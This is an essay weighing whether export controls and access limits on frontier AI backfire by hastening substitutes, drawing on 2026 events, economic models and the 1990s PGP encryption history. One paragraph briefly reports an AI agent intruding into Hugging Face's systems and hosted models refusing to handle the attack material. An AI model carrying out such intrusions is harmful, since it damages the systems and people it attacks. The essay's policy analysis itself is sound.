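# Does restricting frontier AI speed up the spread it is meant to prevent?

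## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

An access restriction is any rule or company decision that limits who may obtain or use software or an AI model. Governments impose such limits mainly through export controls, which are laws that require a licence to supply listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. Companies impose them by running a model on their own computers and choosing who may use it. The usual aim is to slow diffusion, the spread of a capability to more people, firms or states. Critics argue that such restrictions do not work, and many add that people shut out of a technology will build or buy another one that nobody controls.

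The argument intensified again on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the order less than three weeks later. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the US government had never enforced export controls against access to an AI model before.

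Commentators quickly found a precedent in the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The technology news site TechCrunch published *From PGP to Mythos*, subtitled "a brief history of export controls that didn't stop anyone". PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is an encryption program from the early 1990s that spread despite the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give the standard account in *Sovereign by necessity?*, in which knowledge of cryptography spread through academic publication and open-source software, industry pressed for change, and the US government had dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000. Even if this account is entirely right, it shows only that the controls failed to hold, not that they made encryption spread faster, which is what critics of AI restrictions often want to prove with it.

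### Encryption, licences and model weights

Encryption uses a mathematical procedure and a key, which is a secret number, to turn a readable message into what looks like noise. Someone without the key can try every possible key. How long that takes depends on the key's length in bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for ordinary computers to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38, far too many for any existing computer. In 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, extended it to "strong" encryption, which they defined by key length, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019). But the procedure itself fits in a journal article, and a competent programmer in any country can turn that article into a working program.

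An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transfer. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 1958 definition, under which export controls should weaken another country's military by enough to outweigh their drawbacks, including any military strength lost at home. The US Export Administration Regulations cover technical knowledge as well as goods, and they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule is why an export order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

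A trained AI model is a file of billions of numbers called weights. With a hosted model, the file stays on the provider's servers and users send requests over a network, usually through an application programming interface (API). The provider can keep records, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with a suitable computer can run and alter it "without ongoing dependence on a centralized provider", as Gomes (2026) puts it in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

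Nobody can take back a published file. Each copy is as good as the original, has no link back to the developer, and can be copied again. An enforcer would have to find and erase every copy in every country, because any one left could spread again. US rules largely accept this. Freely published software generally falls outside the Export Administration Regulations, as Stout (2026) notes in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. The US government did try to control weights with a rule in January 2025, which it rescinded that May, but the rule applied only to closed models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control on publication, but thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

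### Futility, delay and backfire

Someone who says "export controls don't work" may be making any of three claims. Futility is the claim that a restriction does not change how far or how fast a capability spreads. Delay is the claim that a restriction postpones the spread without stopping it. Backfire is the claim that a restriction makes a capability spread faster or further than it otherwise would.

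Suppose a government bars the export of a program in year 0, and in year 3 a foreign group releases a free substitute, an independently supplied program that does the job well enough. The release alone doesn't show that the restriction failed, as critics claim, because the effect depends on what would have happened without the restriction. If the group would have released the substitute in year 3 anyway, the restriction was futile. If the group would have finished in year 1 with the original to learn from, the restriction delayed the substitute by two years. If nobody abroad would have made a substitute before year 6 while the original was on sale, the restriction backfired by speeding up its release.

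Let T₁ be the date the substitute appears with the restriction, and T₀ the date it would appear without it. Futility means T₁ = T₀, delay means T₁ > T₀, and backfire means T₁ < T₀. We can observe only T₁, because T₀ belongs to a course of events that did not happen. The fact that the substitute appeared therefore does nothing to establish backfire.

Without the restriction in this example, foreigners would have had the original program from year 0. So a restriction can bring the substitute forward from year 6 to year 3 and still leave foreigners without the capability for three years. Whether it backfired depends on what the government feared. If it feared foreigners having the capability at all, the restriction delayed that by three years. If it feared use that nobody can monitor or cut off, a free program in year 3 may well be worse than six years of supervised sales. This distinction matters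 a good deal for AI, because a provider can supervise a hosted model but nobody can supervise every copy of an open-weight one.

Writers on the subject easily switch between these claims. Stout, for example, calls for an end to export controls that "fail to achieve their aims" but concedes that "at best, export controls buy time". Stout also argues that chip controls helped produce the Chinese workarounds that officials now cite to justify more controls. These statements can all be true if each concerns a different technology, outcome or period, but not if they all concern the release date of a single substitute.

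Whether a restriction works can depend heavily on the period considered. In Brajeshwar's thread about the TechCrunch article on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter said that chip controls were speeding up China's progress. Another replied that the controls were only ever meant to slow China down in the short and medium term. Both could be right, since a restriction may hold a rival back for three years and leave it stronger after ten. Anonymous comments aren't evidence about chips, but a third commenter asked the right question, which was whether China had invested more than it would have without the controls.

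Records from before a restriction can help answer the question, because if a foreign team had already started work, the restriction did not start it. It also helps to compare a similar product or country that the restriction did not cover, or to find a change of pace that no other cause explains. The mere fact that a development followed a restriction is much weaker evidence. For example, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the Chinese laboratory Z.ai's release of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, one day after the June order, as a response to it. But Z.ai must have trained the model before the order went out, so the order cannot explain why the model existed, though it may have influenced how Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 and how many customers adopted it.

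### What one can measure

"Spread" covers several outcomes, and a restriction may do well on one and badly on another.

The most direct evidence is whether the targeted actor gets the capability. A government usually aims a restriction at a particular actor, such as a hostile army or a criminal group. That actor may get the capability without a substitute, through leakage, which is the escape of the restricted item or of what it can do. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export administration, writes that this ordinarily happens when sellers or officials fail to check customers properly, or when criminals divert the goods.

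When an uncontrolled substitute appears also matters, but the date depends on the buyer, because a product good enough for a small business may be useless to an intelligence service. Reinsch observes that buyers cut off from American technology will take something inferior if it is better than nothing. Anyone who dates the substitute therefore has to specify whose needs it met.

A further measure is how many people adopt the substitute, since a model can be available without being used. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. This large shift is evidence of adoption on one platform. Taken alone, it is poor evidence of backfire, because they also report that these models cost a fraction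 of what their rivals do, and customers may have chosen them for the price.

Finally, a restriction can create organised opposition. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* says the encryption disputes left a lasting tradition of activism among security professionals, lawyers, academics, open-source advocates and hobbyists. For example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s on the principle that code is speech, and has condemned the order against Anthropic on the same principle. Such opposition can end a restriction or make the next one politically harder to impose, but it does not by itself spread the capability.

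These measures can conflict within a single case. Stout cites research by Ernest Liu and colleagues on a 2007 US rule that tightened controls on exports to China. The rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, which would count as success. But it also pushed the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents in the controlled technologies, which would be a reason for concern.

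### Who argues what

Advocates of openness base much of their case on the claim that restrictions are futile. EFF holds that others are already closing whatever gap Mythos opened, and that the order therefore mostly kept good tools from people who fix software flaws. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* argues most bluntly that export controls cannot work on mathematics, because researchers publish it and competitors rebuild it.

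The backfire argument depends on more mechanisms. Reinsch describes a commercial one, in which strict controls lead buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives, and he counts encryption among the examples. Gomes argues that restriction without a supervised alternative drives demand into informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation. Gomes's evidence includes a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people evade bans, but not that bans increase the number of people using AI. Gomes's own thesis is the more modest claim that restriction may displace risk.

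*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the best short argument for control, though it does not take a side. A government might avoid pointless restrictions by restricting a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do elsewhere. But nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late. On this argument, even a short delay could be worth having, and evidence that substitutes eventually appeared would be irrelevant.

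Supporters of control have their own historical precedent in CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated their restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that, for practical purposes, CoCom worked. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, also call the Cold War controls largely successful and explain why they were so stable. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 percent of American research and development, so leading firms were reluctant to anger it. By 2024 its share was 19 percent, and many of those firms depended on sales to China. On their account, much of CoCom's stability came from conditions that no longer exist, which matters for any comparison with PGP. They propose stricter controls paired with tax credits for the companies that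 lose sales.

A different reply is that the encryption comparison fails. A commenter in the Hacker News thread argued that Mythos is a service customers buy from an American company, whereas PGP was source code that anyone could obtain and compile. A hosted model therefore has a point of control that published mathematics lacks. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman concludes that Washington showed it could effectively deny foreigners Fable 5, and likens American control of such models to a chokepoint in a shipping lane. Froman also expects some countries to turn to domestic or open models as a result, even inferior ones.

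This objection weakens only part of the comparison, because it concerns access to one company's product. A rival could still train its own model on the hosted model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The objection no longer applies once somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, because the copying problem of the 1990s then returns. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accordingly warns that people will get around any single point of control, and recommends several layers of control, including limits on access to running models.

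Even then, AI differs greatly from encryption in who can build it. A programmer with a journal article could write a program like PGP, but training a frontier model takes computing power that very few organisations have. Gomes cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in the United States and about 15 percent in China. Once one of those few organisations publishes a model's weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it. The counterfactual for AI therefore depends largely on whether a handful of laboratories would have built such a model and given it away if Washington had left the original on sale.

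## Models of when a restriction speeds up substitutes

A restriction usually gives anyone who might build a substitute more reason to do so, because customers who have lost the original want a replacement. It also takes away a product the builders could have studied, copied or used as a tool. The substitute arrives sooner than it would have without the restriction (T₁ < T₀) only if the extra effort speeds up the work more than the lost help slows it.

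Whether a restriction speeds up a substitute depends on both how much it raises a rival's budget and how much it reduces what each dollar achieves. Suppose, as an invented example, that a foreign laboratory would finish an open model in 24 months without the restriction. If the restriction doubles the laboratory's budget but cuts what each dollar achieves by a third, work goes 4/3 as fast and the model arrives in 18 months. If it cuts what each dollar achieves by 60 percent, the model arrives in 30 months. Showing that a restriction made rivals try harder is therefore not enough to show that it backfired.

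### Why rivals try harder

The most familiar mechanism is protected demand. A newcomer has to beat the original to win customers while the original is cheap and on sale, but only has to be better than nothing once it is gone. Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, showed that a firm may license its technology to a potential rival to reduce the rival's incentive to do its own research. An export restriction forbids a company to use that strategy abroad. However, Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, found that licensing removes wasteful research spending but can also encourage research in a two-firm market under some conditions.

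The same logic applies to countries. In the growth model of *Endogenous structural transformation in economic development* (2020), a developing country with cheap access to foreign technology does best to adopt it, because reinventing it is inefficient. If the leading countries embargo their know-how, the developing country's government has to decide when to switch from adoption to its own research.

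There is good causal evidence that protection can build up an industry. The Napoleonic Wars shielded some regions of the French Empire from British trade more than others. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) found that the better-protected regions expanded mechanised cotton spinning more, and that regions that gained more capacity this way still did more mechanised spinning in the long run. But the French were adopting machines that already existed, and a comparison between regions can't show how fast France as a whole would have mechanised without the war. Juhász also told the American Economic Association that such arguments for protection work only for countries behind the technological frontier, and that technology and people now cross borders much more easily. Most foreign AI developers are behind the frontier, but they may catch up without protection because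 know-how now moves more easily.

Publicity is a weaker mechanism. When the US government orders a model off foreign markets, other governments learn that American officials think the model matters. This would be valuable news if the developer had kept the model secret, but AI companies normally announce what their models can do, so an order adds political urgency more than technical information.

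A restriction can lead people who think it is unjust to work unpaid on a replacement. These volunteers can contribute a lot when the project mainly needs skilled programming, as an encryption program did. They can contribute much less to building a frontier model, which mainly needs computing power on a scale they can't supply. They can still adapt a published model to cheaper hardware and write tools that make it easy to run, so resentment probably does more to spread an open AI model than to create one.

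Hedging by governments matters more, because governments can pay for computing power. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why they might hedge. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. In 2012 American and European sanctions forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. A hosted AI model gives the provider's home government similar opportunities, since the provider can keep records and close accounts.

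States that are treated this way, or fear they will be, have reason to reduce their dependence. According to Farrell and Newman, an American decision to exclude the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from global supply chains appears to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Western threats to cut Russia off from SWIFT may help explain reported Russian interest in a payment system with no central authority. Because fear alone can prompt this response, a restriction aimed at one country may also speed up substitutes in others. But Farrell and Newman do not claim to predict which states will respond this way. States stay in a network as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and some may be unable to replace it. Farrell and Newman doubted, for example, whether the European Union could build the institutions for an independent payment channel.

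Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model hedging formally, again with finance as the main example. A payment service becomes more useful as more people use it, so one dominant service keeps every alternative small and less useful. Governments that expect the dominant country to exploit its position subsidise a home alternative and restrict the foreign service. In the simplest version, every country cuts itself off completely, and all of them end up worse off than they would be without coercion or hedging. The dominant country can therefore gain by committing to limit its coercion.

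In their model, a country's power also falls steeply once it controls slightly less than all of an input. Going from 95 percent control to 85 percent makes a large difference, because the extra 10 percent can give a medium-sized country a workable alternative. An open AI model could therefore weaken American leverage considerably even if most customers stayed with American products. The comparison with payments is imperfect, because a language model answers a question about as well however few other people use it. Its users are therefore freer to leave than a bank that needs to reach other banks.

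*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two powers that sell inputs such as advanced chips to each other and compete to sell products such as AI to everyone else. In the model, each power is more likely to restrict sales to its rival when their final products are close substitutes. If that is right, governments tend to impose controls when the rival's product is already close to their own. We should then expect the historical record to show rival products appearing soon after restrictions, even if the restrictions did nothing to speed them up.

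### Why the effort achieves less

Developers learn a good deal from using a rival's product. They can measure their own model against it, see which tasks have become feasible, and have it write code for their research. They can also train on its outputs, which is called distillation. A developer who loses access has to learn by trial and error what a customer could find out quickly. Imitation therefore becomes harder immediately, whereas any new laboratory or chip factory built in response takes years to complete. A restriction could therefore delay substitutes at first and speed them up later.

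A restriction deprives rival developers of a model's help only if it cuts off their access. A well-funded laboratory may be able to buy accounts through intermediaries, while an ordinary foreign business loses the service. In that case the restriction sends customers to the laboratory without ending its access to the original model, which is the combination most likely to backfire. A provider that closed the accounts of suspected imitators but kept serving ordinary businesses would withhold the model's help without sending customers to the imitators.

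### Who a restriction delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents the most detailed model of withheld AI, though it addresses a related question. In the model, a laboratory already has an AI system useful for both attack and defence. It can offer controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them at once with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. When access is controlled, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, look for substitutes, and so do defenders, such as the many people who maintain software. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait for public access.

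Each group that looks for a substitute finds one at a constant rate λ per year. The chance of success in the next week therefore doesn't depend on how long the group has been searching, and the average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent routes, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release, λ is the sum of their rates. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These values are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

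To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each one spends with the capability and gives less weight to later years through a discount rate ρ. Permanent access from today is worth 1/ρ. Access from time T onwards is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ, and averaging over the possible values of T gives

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

With ρ at 0.35, adversaries get discounted access of 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, and defenders get 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Discounted access, A, always rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more of it than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Immediate release would give both groups the maximum of 2.86, adding about 0.95 to the defenders' total and 0.77 to the adversaries'.

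An incident in July 2026 shows how a restriction can delay defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was investigating an AI agent's intrusion into its systems. Commercial hosted models refused requests that contained real attack material, so the response team finished the work on its own copy of GLM-5.2, an open model. Commey notes that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so the case can't show how often this happens or how much difference the open model made.

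It does not follow from the access result that release is better. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any substitutes under restriction, so they gain almost the full 2.86 from release. And nobody can recall published weights. In a simplified version where harm is proportional to capability, Commey finds that release can overtake control once adversaries find substitutes fast enough. The threshold is

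λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

Here θ is the net loss from release if adversaries could never have found a substitute, divided by the harm they would do with the model from the first day onwards. If θ is 0.5, release is better if the adversaries' average wait for a substitute is under about 2.9 years. If θ is 0.8, the wait has to be under about 8.6 months. If θ is 1 or more, control is better however fast adversaries are, and if θ is zero or less, release is always better.

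A defender-first window helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's baseline values (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95), a one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If defenders instead take two years on average and adversaries three months, the figure falls to 11 percent, and no window, however long, could do better than one in nine. A laboratory may also choose too short a window. In a similar model, Landolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, point out that the laboratory weighs its own cost of waiting against the defenders' welfare.

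Commey compared policies across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights did best overall in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These figures are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the input ranges Commey chose. With narrower ranges, controlled access did best in only 7.7 percent of combinations. With wider ones, it did best in 32.3 percent and safeguarded open weights in 33.4 percent. Opportunistic misuse mattered more than the speed of adversaries. The share of combinations in which controlled access did best rose from 2.5 percent in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38.2 percent in the highest, but fell only from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter of adversary speeds to 12.9 percent in the fastest.

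None of this is evidence of backfire. The access result compares adversaries with defenders, but showing backfire requires comparing adversaries with and without the restriction. In Commey's model, publishing the weights, immediately or after a head start for defenders, can only bring the capability to adversaries sooner, so a restriction can never speed it up for them. The substitution rates also stay the same however strict the restriction is. Commey derives them from the effort each group chooses, but leaves letting that effort respond to "the intensity of restriction" for future work. Landolt and colleagues similarly fix the capabilities of each model generation.

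The two questions also involve different alternatives. Commey compares controlled access with published weights. When an export order cuts foreign customers off from a hosted model, the alternative is that they keep their access, which is close to Commey's controlled access.

### When an earlier substitute outweighs the gain

The following example uses invented numbers to add the missing effect. Suppose an open substitute arrives after 24 months on average if foreigners can use a monitored hosted model, and after 15 months if they can't. Monitored access does harm h per month, and an uncontrolled copy does harm u per month. Without the restriction, the world suffers 24 months of h before the substitute arrives. With the restriction, it suffers no harm for 15 months and then 9 months of u. After month 24 the two cases are the same. The restriction therefore prevents 24h of harm and adds 9u,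 so it reduces total harm only if u is below 24h/9, or about 2.7h.

In general, the restriction pays while u/h is below T₀/(T₀ − T₁). The break-even point is very sensitive to how much earlier the substitute arrives:

| Substitute arrives with the restriction | Months earlier than without it | Restriction pays while u is below |
|---|---|---|
| Month 22 | 2 | 12h |
| Month 15 | 9 | 2.7h |
| Month 6 | 18 | 1.3h |

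So a restriction can speed up a substitute and still be worthwhile. The ratio of u to h is probably the hardest number to estimate. It would be high if the provider's monitoring catches most attackers and the open copy complies with all their requests, and close to 1 if the monitoring catches very few.

The break-even point also depends on other assumptions. If the restriction leaks and half of the monitored harm continues during the first 15 months, the break-even point falls from 2.7h to about 1.8h. If later harm is discounted at Commey's rate of 0.35 a year, it rises to about 3.4h. The calculation also omits the hosted model's benefits. If those exceed its harm, the restriction does more harm than good even when the substitute arrives no sooner.

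### Whether use moves out of sight

Gomes focuses more on u and h than on dates. If restriction displaces AI use, as Gomes argues, that use moves to where fewer people can audit it. Gomes expects much less of this if governments combine restriction with monitored cloud services and subsidised access. Gomes also accepts that limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

People find other routes, at least to a consumer chatbot. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italians turned to tools that bypass internet blocks after Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023. The study also compared Italian programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub with programmers in Austria and France. Among Italian programmers with an employer or other affiliation, the likelihood of releasing software fell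 by about half for two business days and then recovered. But the study found no significant effect on its other measures of output, or on programmers without an affiliation, which weakens the evidence that the block disrupted programmers' work.

Workarounds did not fully replace the lost access. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also reports a sudden jump in attempts to get round the Italian ban, but still finds that the ban affected output. Many organisations forbid circumvention tools on their computers, so their employees could not easily use them at work.

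*Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) used tell-tale words such as "delve" to detect ChatGPT use in scientific preprints (papers posted before peer review). By August 2023 about 12.6 percent of preprints showed signs of it, and use was 7.7 percent higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer the service. This is strong evidence that the restriction failed to keep scientists out, but weak evidence that it increased use, because scientists who don't write in English at home need more help with it. To allow for this, the study compared Asian countries where English is not an official language and still found more use in the restricted ones, but those countries differ in many other ways.

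The new routes are often less visible, as Gomes expects. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 "shadow" services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 where the official service isn't available. Researchers had used them in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. When a provider's model does receive a request through such a service, the provider sees the reseller's account, not the person who asked.

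The same study, however, shows that many of these customers did not get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 connections to models sold by three of the services, and 11 failed a check of whether the model was the one advertised. On a set of medical questions, one Google model scored about 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the shadow ones. A customer who gets a weaker model than advertised has left the developer's oversight without obtaining the restricted capability. Low prices also attract customers to these services, so the restriction explains only part of their business.

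Gomes also assumes that someone could see the activity before the restriction. That is true of hosted models but not of open-weight ones, which are Gomes's main subject. People who run downloaded weights on private computers are already unobserved, so a limit on publishing new weights can't make them less visible. Gomes cites the spread of programs that run models on home computers as evidence of displacement, but people may choose these programs for privacy or price with or without restrictions.

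The remaining question is how much use a restriction shifts elsewhere and how much it stops. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. To judge whether the controls reduced the total number of chips Chinese buyers obtained, we would also need to know how many they would otherwise have bought openly.

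## The case record of PGP and other encryption software, 1991 to 1999

People who wrote encryption software in the 1990s or copied it abroad often explained their reasons in testimony, interviews and mailing-list posts. A reader can use their accounts to examine whether US controls caused each step in the spread of PGP and similar programs or only failed to prevent it.

### Why Zimmermann released PGP

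Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote PGP to protect email on ordinary computers. It used public-key cryptography, in which each person has two mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the secret key unlocks it, so two people can write to each other without first meeting to agree on a key. Academics had published the idea in the 1970s. Three MIT professors patented one version, called RSA, in the United States and founded RSA Data Security to sell it.

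In a March 1993 interview, *Internet Code Ring!*, Zimmermann said that he had written parts of the program as early as 1986 and hoped to sell them. He began serious work in December 1990, by which time he had decided to give PGP away because he thought this would be politically useful. He learned of S.266, an anti-crime bill before the Senate, only after he had started.

A clause in the US *Senate Bill 266* (1991) called on communications companies to ensure that the government could read messages when the law authorised it. The clause only expressed "the sense of Congress" and, according to its official description, would not amend existing wiretap laws. Zimmermann said in *Zimmermann testimony to House subcommittee* (1993) that the bill "mandated back doors", but in *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996) he called the measure non-binding. He told Jon that he expected Congress to build a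 binding law on it later and wanted to release PGP first.

The journalist Simson Garfinkel, in *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*, also writes that S.266 inspired Zimmermann to finish the program. So the bill probably hurried the release of something he already meant to publish. This is decent evidence that fear of a restriction can bring software out sooner. But the feared restriction was domestic and never became law. The Senate dropped the clause within about a week of PGP's release, and Zimmermann credited civil liberties and industry groups, not PGP, with its removal. He also had a financial reason to finish, since he had missed five mortgage payments while writing the program.

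The export controls explain even less about the first release. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), Zimmermann recalled sending the program to two friends on 5 June 1991. One, Allan Hoeltje, posted it to Peacenet, a network that political activists worldwide could reach. The other, Kelly Goen, posted it to bulletin boards and to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. Zimmermann asked Goen to mark the Usenet posting "US only", believing that this label controlled where the posting went, but it was advisory and had little effect. On this account, PGP first went abroad partly because its author misunderstood Usenet, and it would have done so just as easily if exporting it had been legal.

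A week before the release, Zimmermann discovered that RSA Data Security and several large companies were backing another standard for encrypted email, Privacy Enhanced Mail (PEM). He expected PEM to crush PGP and briefly considered dropping the project. PEM is a clue to what might have happened without PGP, because internet standards researchers had begun developing it independently of Zimmermann in the 1980s. Zimmermann told Jon that the US government was promoting programs based on it. PEM would have been a weaker substitute, since it encrypted messages with 56-bit keys. It also spread slowly. Wired's *Pretty Good Privacy Gets Pretty Legal* (1994) reported that few people had adopted PEM because programs that used it were hard to find.

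### How PGP moved to Europe

The version of PGP that spread in 1991 ran only on MS-DOS and encrypted messages with Bass-O-Matic, a cipher of Zimmermann's own design that Garfinkel describes as insecure. Volunteers in several countries then rebuilt the program with Zimmermann. They replaced Bass-O-Matic with an established cipher called IDEA, adapted PGP to Unix and other systems, and translated it into about ten languages. They released version 2.0 from the Netherlands in September 1992.

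The export rules did have an effect here, though a smaller one than the usual story suggests. When Zimmermann explained the European release to Jon, he first mentioned patents. RSA's patent applied only in the United States, and the company had agreed not to sue him if he stopped distributing PGP there. He added that a European release "defuses the export control issues", because Americans could lawfully import the program. The patent alone was a good reason to publish in Europe, so we can't tell whether the export rules changed the location, let alone the date.

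The rules also made it harder for Americans to help openly. In 1994 Zimmermann thanked two of the main contributors to PGP in *Author's preface to the book* (1995), his introduction to the printed source code, but left out a third, the American programmer Hal Finney. He later added a note explaining that Finney had lived "within easy reach of US prosecutors". Finney worked on the project anyway, but others in the same position may have decided not to, and they would not appear in the acknowledgements.

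### The Customs investigation

US Customs took an interest in the case shortly after the release of PGP 2.0. In October 1993 Zimmermann told a House subcommittee that he was a target of a criminal investigation and that his lawyer had advised him not to discuss it. The investigation ended on 11 January 1996. CDT's *Victory for Zimmermann, Fundamental Privacy Issues Remain* (1996) reprints the announcement, in which the US Attorney for Northern California declined to prosecute anyone over the June 1991 Usenet posting and refused to give reasons.

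Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, suggested several reasons why the government might have dropped the case. Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or the government might have feared that a court would rule that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption was still illegal and that people who did it would probably face prosecution. The prosecutor made the same point to The Irish Times, in *Zimmermann case dropped*.

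The investigation is the part of the PGP story most likely to have backfired. In the 1994 preface Zimmermann wrote that PGP's "forbidden" flavour gave it "an extra popularity kick", and that the government might have helped it spread by making his case famous. He knew PGP's users well, so his opinion deserves some weight. But in March 1993 he had told Jon that PGP had grown since the previous September because version 2.0 ran on Unix, the system that most internet sites used. Version 2.0 and the Customs investigation arrived within months of each other, so a rise in PGP's popularity after 1992 fits both explanations. He also told the House subcommittee in October 1993 that PGP had already become the worldwide standard for encrypting email. If that was true, much of the growth happened during the first year of the roughly three-year investigation.

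Fear of prosecution may have slowed the spread of encryption software. When the Zimmermann case closed, Garfinkel told AP (1996) that prosecutors wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a trial but "still want everyone scared". Any programmers who read about Zimmermann and decided to work on something else are much harder to count than the journalists who wrote about him.

### The MIT version

The next important release arose from a patent dispute and had little to do with export law. RSA Data Security regarded PGP as a theft of its patented method and pressed universities and online services to remove the program. According to Wired, MIT's network manager, Jeffrey Schiller, and a vice president, James Bruce, wanted the public to have strong encryption and spent early 1994 looking for a settlement. Two rounds of talks failed. Then in March RSA released a new version of RSAREF, a free toolkit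 whose licence allowed noncommercial use of the patented method. Schiller and Bruce saw that Zimmermann could replace his own code for that method with RSA's, so that PGP would inherit the licence.

MIT announced the result, PGP 2.5, in May 1994. RSA objected that this version could exchange messages with older, infringing copies. Two weeks later MIT replaced it with PGP 2.6, which after 1 September would produce messages that the older copies could not read. Americans could now use PGP for free without fear of a patent suit. Wired reports that the government's plans for wiretap-ready telephones, again a domestic policy, had made Zimmermann work harder to distribute PGP, "particularly in the US".

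MIT offered PGP only to Americans, but version 2.6 soon reached Europe over the internet. The users' guide *pgp-faq* describes a later international version, 2.6.3i, as basically MIT's program, developed from illegally exported source code. Foreign users were still relying on leaked American work as well as on work done abroad. If the controls had pushed Europeans to build a substitute, one would expect them to have stopped depending on American programmers.

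### Exporting a program as a book

Zimmermann found a lawful way to export PGP by printing its source code as a book. The State Department had already allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which contained printed source code, and Zimmermann thought officials would find it politically difficult to ban a book that anyone could read in a library. MIT Press published PGP's source code in 1995, in a form that a reader could scan back into a computer. The licence in *PGP International Freeware, Version 5.0 (Source Code Version)* (1997), from Zimmermann's company Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., refers to a clause in the export regulations that exempted printed encryption code from control.

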